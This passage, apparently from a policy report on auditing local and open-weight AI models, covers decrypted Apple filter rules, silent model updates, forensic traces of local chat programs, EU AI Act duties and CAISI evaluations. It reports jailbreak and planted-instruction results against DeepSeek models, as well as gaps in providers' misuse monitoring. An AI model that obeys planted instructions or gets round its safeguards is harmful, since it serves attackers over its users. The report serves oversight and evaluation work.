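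Hanff also observed that the "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar sent every query to Google's servers, although a user who knew about the local model file might assume that the button used it. The local model served less visible features, such as help with writing in a text box. Finding a model on a computer therefore doesn't show that it produced a particular answer. An auditor has to trace the request, as West and colleagues did, or disconnect the computer from the internet and see whether the feature still works.

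### Apple Intelligence's instructions and filters

Outsiders can sometimes read the instructions a company gives its model. In August 2024 a Reddit user looking through a test version of macOS found plain text files with instructions for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. The instructions for one email feature included "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information." For a feature that turns photos into a story, Apple instructed the model to avoid religious, political, violent and sad themes.

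Apple encrypted the files that contain its filter rules, but in 2025 a developer known as BlueFalconHD obtained the key from a running Apple program and published decrypted copies. The rules list words and patterns that make the software reject a text, or remove or replace part of it. Different languages and regions have separate lists.

Files like these are a form of outside-the-box access, which users of closed models rarely get. They show what Apple wanted to prevent, and anyone can read them without a background in machine learning. They are poor evidence of what the model does, because a model instructed not to make things up may still do so, and an auditor can only find out by asking it questions. Filter rules are easier to verify, since an auditor can enter a listed phrase and see whether the software blocks it. The result applies only to the model on the device, however. Apple Intelligence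 passes some requests to Private Cloud Compute, and the files on a Mac don't necessarily describe every filter used there.

The instructions also came from a test version, and Apple could rewrite them before release. Apple made a similar point about NeuralHash in 2021, replying that people were looking at something unfinished. Outsiders can't easily refute this, because only Apple knows which version it regards as final.

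### Silent updates

A finding about a closed on-device model applies to one version on one kind of device. West and colleagues tested TikTok 32.1.5 and Instagram 309.1.0.41.113 on a Google Pixel 4. When they examined Instagram again after publishing their results, they found a new model with more than 1,500 concepts, about three times as many as before. Their measurements of the old model may not apply to the new one, and repeating them would require finding the model again and building new test pictures.

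Because Chrome updates its model without interruption, the model can change in the middle of an audit. The only sign may be a failed prompt, which Google says can happen if a prompt is running during the switch. Ellis and Steiner (2025), an exchange on a mailing list for developers testing Chrome's AI features, confirms that users won't know when an update has happened and that Chrome deliberately hides the version from web pages.

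Chrome's model could change during an audit. Over two weeks, the time West and colleagues spent on TikTok's model, Chrome would check for new adapters about 14 times and might also receive a new base model. If the failure rate were 2% under the old model and 6% under the new one, and the switch came halfway through the tests, the auditor would report 4%, which is wrong for both. The auditor can detect a change by hashing the model and adapter files before and after each batch of tests, or prevent one by keeping the machine offline if the feature works offline. Neither precaution shows which version other people have. Since the variant depends on the hardware, two people in the same office could be using different models on the same day.

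Makers have good reasons to update models quickly. For example, if someone finds a prompt that makes a model leak private text, users are better off with an overnight fix. But auditors lack a public record of the changes. A list of version numbers, dates and file hashes would let others judge whether an old finding still applies, without revealing the weights.

### Legal risk and the case for secrecy

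Developers of open-weight models let people study them within the terms of the licence, but taking apart a closed model may break a contract or a law. Many software licences forbid reverse engineering. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also prohibits bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work, and encryption around a model could count as such a lock. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress renewed a temporary exemption for good-faith security research but refused to add one for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the terms and account controls of online services, not from the ban on bypassing locks. That reasoning applies better to hosted models than to an encrypted model file on a researcher's own phone.

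European law is somewhat more permissive. Under the EU's software directive, a lawful user may observe, study and test a program while running it, regardless of the licence terms, but may translate its code back into readable form only for narrow purposes. It is unsettled whether a model's weights count as a program.

These risks affect what researchers do. West and colleagues consulted their university's lawyers, opened new accounts, avoided other users and tried to stay within the apps' terms of service. They also did not copy the weights, so they could not run the gradient searches and internal measurements that white-box access would have allowed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel informed Apple and Microsoft of their findings in advance and share their scripts only with legitimate researchers who ask, after an ethical review. Limiting access to the scripts is sensible, but it makes their results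 harder for outsiders to repeat. Ygvar used what seems to be an invented name to publish a tool for converting a closed model.

One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise of protection for people who follow agreed rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The proposal deals mainly with hosted models, where losing an account ends the research. For a model on a phone, the promise would also have to cover breaking encryption and copying the model file for study. A promise from the app's developer might not be enough, because many apps use a model licensed from another company, which could still sue.

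Companies have reasons to protect their models. A rival that copies the file benefits from expensive training without paying for it, and Sun and colleagues estimated that one leaked model could cost those affected millions of dollars. Some of the exposed models check that a bank customer's face belongs to a live person, and a fraudster with the weights could practise on a private copy until a fake passed. West and colleagues acknowledge that the checks that hindered their work also protect users from tampering.

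The argument for secrecy is strongest when a model is meant to catch people who are trying to evade it. Someone with a copy of NeuralHash can alter an illegal picture until its fingerprint changes. But Educated Guesswork noted that concealing the algorithm would have undercut Apple's claim that outsiders could verify the system, and that the secret would probably have come out eventually. It added that people could avoid the scan by turning off iCloud photo sharing. Microsoft never published its own image matcher, PhotoDNA, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested it using leaked code. In both cases, secrecy delayed independent measurement more than it kept the software from people willing to break the law.

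A company could allow much of this research without sharing its weights. Casper and colleagues' idea of de facto white-box access would work on a phone as well as on a server. A test mode could let a registered researcher submit inputs, read the scores and see exactly which version produced them. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel needed little more than this kind of access to find their false matches, and West and colleagues would not have needed a modified operating system or two weeks in a dark room.

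A test mode would still not reveal what a company does with the scores. The Wisconsin team proposes app labels, modelled on the privacy labels in app stores, that would state what a local model analyses, when it runs, what it outputs and for what purpose. As the team admits, nobody has settled who would write or check these labels, and developers already have trouble filling in the existing ones correctly. An outsider with a phone could confirm most of a label by experiment. To confirm the stated purpose, they would need to see the company's internal records, which companies rarely show to anyone who can't compel them to.

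## What records remain when a model runs on the user's own machine

When a model may have harmed someone, an investigator needs to know what it did on a particular day, which tests of its abilities can't show. The evidence would be the prompt, the output, the exact version of the model and its settings. A hosted service can routinely collect all of this, but on a user's own machine, the remaining records depend mostly on which program the user installed.

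### Who holds the evidence

| | Hosted service | Organisation's own server | Private device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The provider, for as long as it keeps them, and often the user | The organisation, if it logs them | The user, if the program saves them |
| Model version | The provider | The organisation | The user |
| Settings and system prompt | The provider, and partly the customer | The organisation | The user, if the program saves them |
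| Who can search many people's records at once | The provider | The organisation, for its own staff and clients | Nobody |

Hosted models can also leave records on the user's machine. A person can install a chat program that sends each request to a hosted model. *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) explains that such programs usually keep the conversation on the user's disk and send it again with every message, because most hosted APIs don't remember earlier ones. The provider may then have little to hand over, though some keep limited logs. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) found that OpenAI's desktop app also leaves chat history on the user's computer, where investigators can recover it even after the user deletes it.

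If a vendor updates a closed on-device model without telling users, the version that gave a harmful answer may be gone by the time anyone investigates the answer.

### What providers learn from traffic

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to write status reports on their victims. The reports identified each victim and estimated how much the gang could take in a final payment, which the gang called the "kill" value. OpenAI banned the accounts. If the gang had run an open-weight model locally, those reports would have existed only on its own computers.

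Providers also exchange evidence with other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian operation, which the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI later passed further signals to industry partners and the authorities. A provider can sometimes identify victims before they know they have been targeted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company found more than 20 organisations targeted by one hacking group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage.

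A provider can also find patterns by comparing records from many accounts. Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. The most common use was making attack tools such as malware, which accounted for 67.3% of the accounts according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, 2026). The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it is poor evidence about those who hid well, and it leaves out anyone who used a local model from the start.

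Monitoring of hosted models can also fail. According to rud.is (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in a classifier, a program that sorts or flags text. The account holder may also not be the person using the model. Anthropic describes a case in which criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

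The case of one ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement, illustrates what providers lose sight of when models run locally. In October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports from this user mentioned locally deployed models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, although OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used them. OpenAI learned of all this only because the user kept sharing the reports with ChatGPT.

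OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag and memes on several social networks, mostly with almost no audience, and the user reported that the platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Any harm that passes through a platform, a bank or a phone network can leave records there, even if the model ran locally. Those records may show that somebody ran a campaign without showing which model wrote the posts. A harmful conversation between one person and a model on their laptop doesn't pass through any of these services.

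### Flaws that nobody can recall

A hosted provider that finds a bug can fix it for all its customers at once by repairing its own servers, without asking them to do anything. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing its most likely words, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

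The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better file and ask download sites to remove the old one, but it can't change or delete the copies people already have. Those copies will keep working offline as long as someone has a computer that can run them.

How much this reduces the value of finding a flaw depends on whom the flaw hurts. A hospital whose model gives wrong drug doses has good reason to replace it as soon as it hears of the problem. But if a simple trick makes a model write convincing threats, people who want threats will prefer to keep the old version, and publishing the flaw may help them identify it. An auditor of a hosted model can avoid this by telling the provider privately and publishing after the repair. That may not work for an open-weight model, because most copies may never be repaired.

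Organisations can still respond to a published finding by choosing a different model, adding a filter or testing models derived from the faulty one for the same fault. Ollama, a popular program for running local models, names each stored part of a model after its hash, so an IT department could also search its computers for a withdrawn version. The search would miss fine-tuned or newly compressed copies because their hashes differ.

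Developers could also put warnings in the software. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes how llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs models on ordinary computers, underlies several other tools, including Ollama and LM Studio. A list of withdrawn models built into llama.cpp could therefore reach users of many programs if they installed the update. Because the code is open, anyone could remove the list.

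An investigator can still run an open-weight model years after the event, as long as someone recorded which one it was. This is an advantage over hosted models, which outsiders may never be able to test again once the provider retires them.

### What local programs leave on the disk

In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed three programs on clean Windows and Linux machines, ran a script of ten prompts on each, shut the machines down and searched the disks. LM Studio, which looks much like a hosted chatbot, saved every prompt and answer, along with the times, model name and settings. Ollama saved every prompt typed at its command line but no answers, and its history file omitted prompts that came from other programs.

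With llama.cpp itself, the records left behind depended on how the user entered the prompt. If the prompt was part of the command that started the program, the computer's command history usually kept it. If the user started the program and then chatted, Murtuza recovered nothing from the disk. The text existed only in working memory, which an investigator would have to copy before the program closed.

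Besides chats, LM Studio can keep text that it extracted from documents the user asked about, even after the user deletes the originals. It also keeps a separate record of requests from scripts and other programs, which don't appear in the visible chat history.

Jeong and colleagues tested whether records can be recovered after a user deletes them through a program's own menus. They used six programs on Windows, deleted some of the records and tried to recover them with a tool they had written. The table shows how many deleted items they recovered. A dash means the study gives no figure, usually because the program lacks that function.

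| Program | Model downloads | Chats | Uploaded files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 5 of 5 | – | – |
| Chatbox | – | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| LM Studio | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Msty | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Jan | 5 of 5 | 50 of 50 | – |
| GPT4All | 0 of 5 | 0 of 50 | – |

Most of the records that remain are unintended side effects of how the programs were designed. Jan's technical log was so detailed that it still held whole conversations after the user had deleted them, along with the user's API keys (passwords for hosted services) in plain text. Chatbox made backups only from time to time, so some of its chats survived and others didn't. The researchers deleted models in five programs, and in four of them they could still tell which models the user had downloaded. An investigator can therefore often show that a model was on a computer, but not what anyone asked it.

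The zeros may understate what can be recovered, because Jeong and colleagues did not search working memory, Windows' own backup copies or the unused disk space where fragments of deleted files can remain. Murtuza expects LM Studio's chat files to be highly recoverable from that space. But neither study tested a machine whose user was trying to hide records. Such a user could encrypt the disk, switch off Ollama's log or run llama.cpp from a USB stick. Both studies tested 2025 versions of the programs, and an update can change what a program saves.

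LM Studio's chat files are also readable text, so someone could edit an answer. A victim could make a harmless reply look dangerous, and a suspect could do the reverse. An investigator therefore has reason to run the model again and check whether it would have written the recorded text.

### Whether a past answer can be reproduced

Computers produce the randomness in a language model's choice of words by calculation. A starting number called a seed determines the whole sequence of random numbers. Many programs that run models use a rule like this:

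chosen word = the candidate with the highest (model's score + temperature × random number)

Suppose the next word could be "Queens", with a score of 5.0, or "New", with a score of 4.6. The seed produces the random numbers 0.2 for "Queens" and 0.9 for "New". At a temperature of 1, these are added to the scores, giving totals of 5.2 and 5.5, so the model writes "New". Anyone with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed should get the same totals and word. At a temperature of 0, the random numbers have no effect, and the model writes "Queens".

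Rounding can change this when two totals are nearly equal. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in the experiment that produced 80 different answers to one prompt, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the researchers made the arithmetic independent of how many requests the server processed together, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the modified version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

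A private computer with one user normally processes one request at a time, so this cause of variation should largely disappear. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports results that matched to the last bit, even across different cards of the same type, when the processor type, software versions, compression method and number of simultaneous requests were the same. The exception was some compressed models, which used a routine that added numbers in whatever order they arrived. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that results matched in all 10,000 runs with llama.cpp on two machines with the same type of processor. A different type of processor changed the model's scores by about one part in ten million. These experiments used data-centre hardware, so they are only indirect evidence about laptops and phones.

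An investigator without the original type of processor can sometimes imitate it. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia processors on an ordinary processor, and checked it on a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that changes the main calculations so that three generations of processor give identical results, but someone would have to install it before the incident. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that rounding differences matter most for models that reason at length before answering.

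However, the investigator can check a recorded answer without having the model generate it again in full. Karvonen and colleagues feed the recorded answer to the model and check, token by token, whether it would have produced the same token. With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched, even though small numerical differences remained. If each token has a 98% chance of matching, a fresh 500-token answer would be identical only about once in 24,000 attempts, but the token-by-token check would still find about 490 matches, far more than an invented answer should produce. About 300 tokens were also enough to distinguish almost perfectly between a model and its 4-bit copy, which would help to establish which of two model files on a disk produced a text.

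Local programs may not save the seed, which this check needs, and neither forensic study reports finding it among the saved settings. Without it, the investigator can calculate how likely the model was to write the text but can't check how each token was chosen. Even a perfect match doesn't show who ran the model, or when. Anyone with the same public model file can generate an answer today and put it in a chat file with last year's date, and the answer will pass the check.

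### Keeping evidence without a central collector

An organisation that runs its own model can keep its own log. For each request, the town council that ranks housing applications would need to record the time, the prompt, the answer, the seed, the number of simultaneous requests, and the hashes and settings of the system. At 10 kilobytes per request and 1,000 requests a day, the log would grow by less than 4 GB a year, about the size of a 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Serving software is beginning to support repeatable answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang, a popular program that lets the user set a seed for each request, though making answers repeatable made it about 34% slower on average.

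Ollama's server log records the time of each request, whether it succeeded and which computer sent it, but it may include the text only if someone has turned on a debugging option. A council that relied on the standard log could show that a request arrived at 10:02 but not what the model answered.

The council could also alter its log after a complaint. Murtuza recommends linking the entries with hashes:

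new hash = hash of (previous hash + new entry)

If someone changes the fifth of 100 entries, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the 95 that follow. The council could still recalculate all of them to hide the change, so it would have to send the latest hash to an outsider, perhaps the audit office, every evening. The outsider would receive a few dozen characters and learn nothing about the applicants. Murtuza proposes this method without testing it. *EigenAI* is closer to practical use, with a receipt that records the seed and settings for each answer so that others can rerun the request. Neither method reveals a request that the operator never logged.

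Users can also donate their records, and many will do so for something in return. WildChat (2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share them. Those conversations passed through the researchers' own service. People who run local models would have to export their files, which LM Studio's readable format makes fairly easy, and remove anything private about themselves or others. Donations are useful for studying common problems, such as wrong medical advice, but scammers won't donate evidence of their scams, and rare harms will usually be missing. If one user in 100 donates, there is a 99% chance that a harm to a single user is not in the collection.

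Incident databases collect reports of harm rather than records of conversations. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, has more than a thousand entries. It needs no access to anyone's computer, and people can use it to compare similar failures across companies. But somebody has to notice the harm, suspect that AI was involved and tell a reporter or the database. If the model ran locally, the entry may never name it, because only the user knows which model it was.

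### The case for leaving no record

The lack of a central record is one of the main reasons people run models locally. Murtuza notes that a history of prompts can be more revealing than a diary, since people try out half-formed thoughts and ask about their health or money. A hosted provider can read such a history, and a government can ask for it. Anthropic, for example, reports twice a year on government requests for data. The developer of a local model has no conversations to hand over, so the police would have to get the user's device, ordinarily with a warrant for a particular person. OpenAI was able to expose a campaign against dissidents because it could read a user's drafts, but a provider under pressure from a less scrupulous government could read a dissident's drafts in the same way.

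Outsiders also learn less from hosted logs than the providers' reports might suggest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but an outsider can't examine the underlying conversations or learn how many networks it missed. Anthropic says it selected the cases it reports for being notable and novel rather than typical. A researcher who wants to know how often a hosted model gives dangerous advice still has to rely on donated conversations, tests or the company's own figures.

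Even so, a hosted log exists, and a court or regulator may be able to obtain it. The provider can also search all its accounts for a victim's name or a sentence from a threatening letter, even when there is no suspect. Disk forensics works only after investigators have found the right computer. If a stranger used a local model to write the letter, the recipient usually doesn't know whose computer was used, and no company can search for the text.

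## Who must answer for a local model and what regulators can demand

When an employer, a bank or a hospital runs a local model, finding the computer is easier than determining who must explain what the model did. Several people and companies are usually involved, and the law places many of its duties on whoever puts the model to a particular use. In Europe, a large share of those duties have not taken effect yet.

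### What each party knows and controls

| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, methods, its own test results | The original release and later versions |
| Modifier, who fine-tunes or compresses the model | The examples or conversion settings | The modified file |
| Distributor, such as a download site | Who uploaded the file, and how often people downloaded it | Whether the file stays on the site |
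| Device maker | The hardware and operating system | Any model that it ships itself |
| Deploying organisation | The purpose, the instructions and the people affected | Whether to use the model, and what follows from its answers |
| User | What they typed and what they did with the answer | The individual decision |

A developer may not know that a firm in another country uses its model to choose staff. The firm knows its applicants but has probably never seen the training data. With a closed on-device model such as Gemini Nano in Chrome, one company is the developer, the distributor and the only party that can update the file, so a regulator at least knows whom to ask.

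### What Europe asks of a model's developer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that organisations build with them. A developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has four main duties:

- write technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to do so;
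- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The Act does not require the training data or code, so an open-weight model can count as open source. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or, like Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, make very large companies seek separate permission.

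According to the Act's preamble, two duties remain because published weights provide a good deal of transparency but reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright. The summary fills only part of this gap. Under the Commission's template, most developers are asked to list only the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. A novelist could learn from the summary that a developer had scraped a particular site, but not whether their novel was in the data.

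The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that it could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the estimate used earlier for OPEN-1B, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

or about one-fourteenth of the threshold. The developer would have to train on about 208 trillion tokens to reach it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its reach, but few models that fit on a laptop seem likely to qualify. For larger models, the sum may be impossible to do from outside. Moonshot AI has not disclosed how much data it used for Kimi K3, so an outsider has to wait for the company to tell the Commission that it has crossed the line.

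Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are insufficient, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an interface or by accessing the source code. The Commission can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

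Regulators gain little from the right to demand access to an open-weight model, because they can already download it. The right to demand documents is more useful. A recall order would end the official release but would not remove copies people had already downloaded. The developer of an open 8-billion-parameter model owes little beyond a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, so the Commission would have few grounds for pursuing the developer if the model marked down women's job applications.

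### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act calls the party with the main duties a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes it on 10,000 old job applications of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times:

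6 × 8 billion × 30 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

The contractor has used about 1/170,000 of the computation that would make it a provider of the model. But computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, because even brief fine-tuning can undo safety training.

The rules for systems, unlike those for models, depend on purpose. Anyone who gives a general-purpose model a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little computation that took. An open-source licence does not change this. Euronews (2025) lists analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications among the high-risk purposes.

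The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, write technical documentation and keep that documentation for ten years. The system must record events automatically, and the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. National authorities can demand the documentation, the logs and the data used to develop the system. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and have found the other evidence insufficient. A contractor would have to hand over its fine-tuning examples, but could not hand over the base model's training data because it never had it.

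The deadlines for these duties changed in July, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the changes later deadlines for many high-risk systems and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. The table combines the new dates, as given by the leasing industry trade association Leaseurope (2026), with those that did not change.

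| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, including hiring tools | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's high-risk duties also don't apply to most private organisations' systems that are already in use when the duties begin, unless someone significantly changes the design afterwards. This favours local models, because a file on an office laptop can stay the same for years. An employer that starts screening applicants with a local model before December 2027 and never changes the system's design might avoid the duties for as long as it keeps the system.

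### Product liability and the duty to disclose

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and, for the first time, explicitly counts software as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, as can a business that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market.

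Injured people often can't prove a defect in software they have no means of examining, so the directive makes proof easier. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

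If a paid health app that runs an open-weight model on the user's phone recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the injured user could ask for the app maker's test results, its instructions to the model and the version it shipped. The app maker could not disclose the conversation if the app never saved it, and the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. The user's phone might be the only place to look for a record of the conversation.

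The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned model for free is therefore not liable, but a company that sells a product containing that model is. Courts will probably have to decide whether a company acts commercially when it publishes weights free of charge to promote its paid services.

For most complaints about AI decisions, the directive's larger limit is that it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of personal data. According to its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems in other kinds of cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

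### American review before release

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI models. Its voluntary review apparently excludes open models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would have to submit them for testing before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), exempt open-weight models might have to undergo review later if their abilities improve sharply.

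Outsiders can't check these accounts against the framework itself because the White House had still not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants it published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview given to big companies.

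The exemption spares small developers a burden, and anyone can test an open model after its release. But testing before release arguably matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

### What the government finds in downloaded models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, would do such tests. The agency's page on the center, now renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of adversaries' systems among its responsibilities. Because the weights of some Chinese models were public, CAISI has repeatedly tested them without needing their developers' agreement.

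CAISI's method is clearest in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It chose a compressed 8-bit version because the Chinese developer Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published test results to check that neither the compression nor a wrong setting had damaged the model. Auditors should take the same precautions with any model they download.

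GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that asked it to build working attacks on the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts and did not test copies with the refusals removed.

The comparison with American models needs some care because CAISI tested their safeguards through the companies' own services, with any additional filters switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 on a bare server, without any filters Z.ai's hosted service may have. CAISI acknowledges that testing through the hosted service might give different results. The figures are a fair guide to what someone running the model locally would get.

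NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that these tests, too, used locally run weights.

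Later tests show why a developer's own figures are no substitute for independent testing. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model seemed level with American models about two months old. On the benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance, some of which are not public, it was about eight months behind. It scored 90% on a well-known public science test, one point less than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but on a private programming test it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

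CAISI combines such results into one score with a method borrowed from school exams, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A gap between two models' scores translates into odds of solving the same task:

ratio of the odds = 10^(difference in scores ÷ 400)

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, which means Opus 4.6 has about 3.1 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would be expected to succeed about 76% of the time. However, a single score doesn't show how a model's ability varies by subject, and a model can be weak at programming and strong at mathematics.

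An audit's results can also depend on the language used for testing. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so an English-only test would have missed most of the effect.

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American testers evaluated the hosted model in between, as reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. With only one success in ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The testers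 also ran only a few of their usual evaluations because of how the model was hosted. They published their results on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the weights. A staged release can therefore give a government time to examine a model, but this one did not give anyone the power to stop the release.

The government's tests have an obvious political side. When NIST published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Because the weights are public, a sceptic can repeat any test that uses public questions, and some results deserve repeating. CAISI's assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on a benchmark for developing attacks, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment two weeks later gives the same model 24% on the same benchmark and does not explain the difference, though a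 change in the setup might account for it. Outsiders can't repeat the tests that use private benchmarks, so they have to trust CAISI's account of them.

CAISI's remit also includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 covers abilities, hijacking and refusals, but does not report a search for backdoors. It went on to publish an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CAISI can publish what it finds, but Z.ai has no duty to reply or fix the model.

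### Export controls and bans

A government has far more leverage over a hosted model than over one that runs locally. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, contrasts this with open-weight models, which developers can no longer control once they publish them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are the time before publication and the supply of chips that developers need for training.

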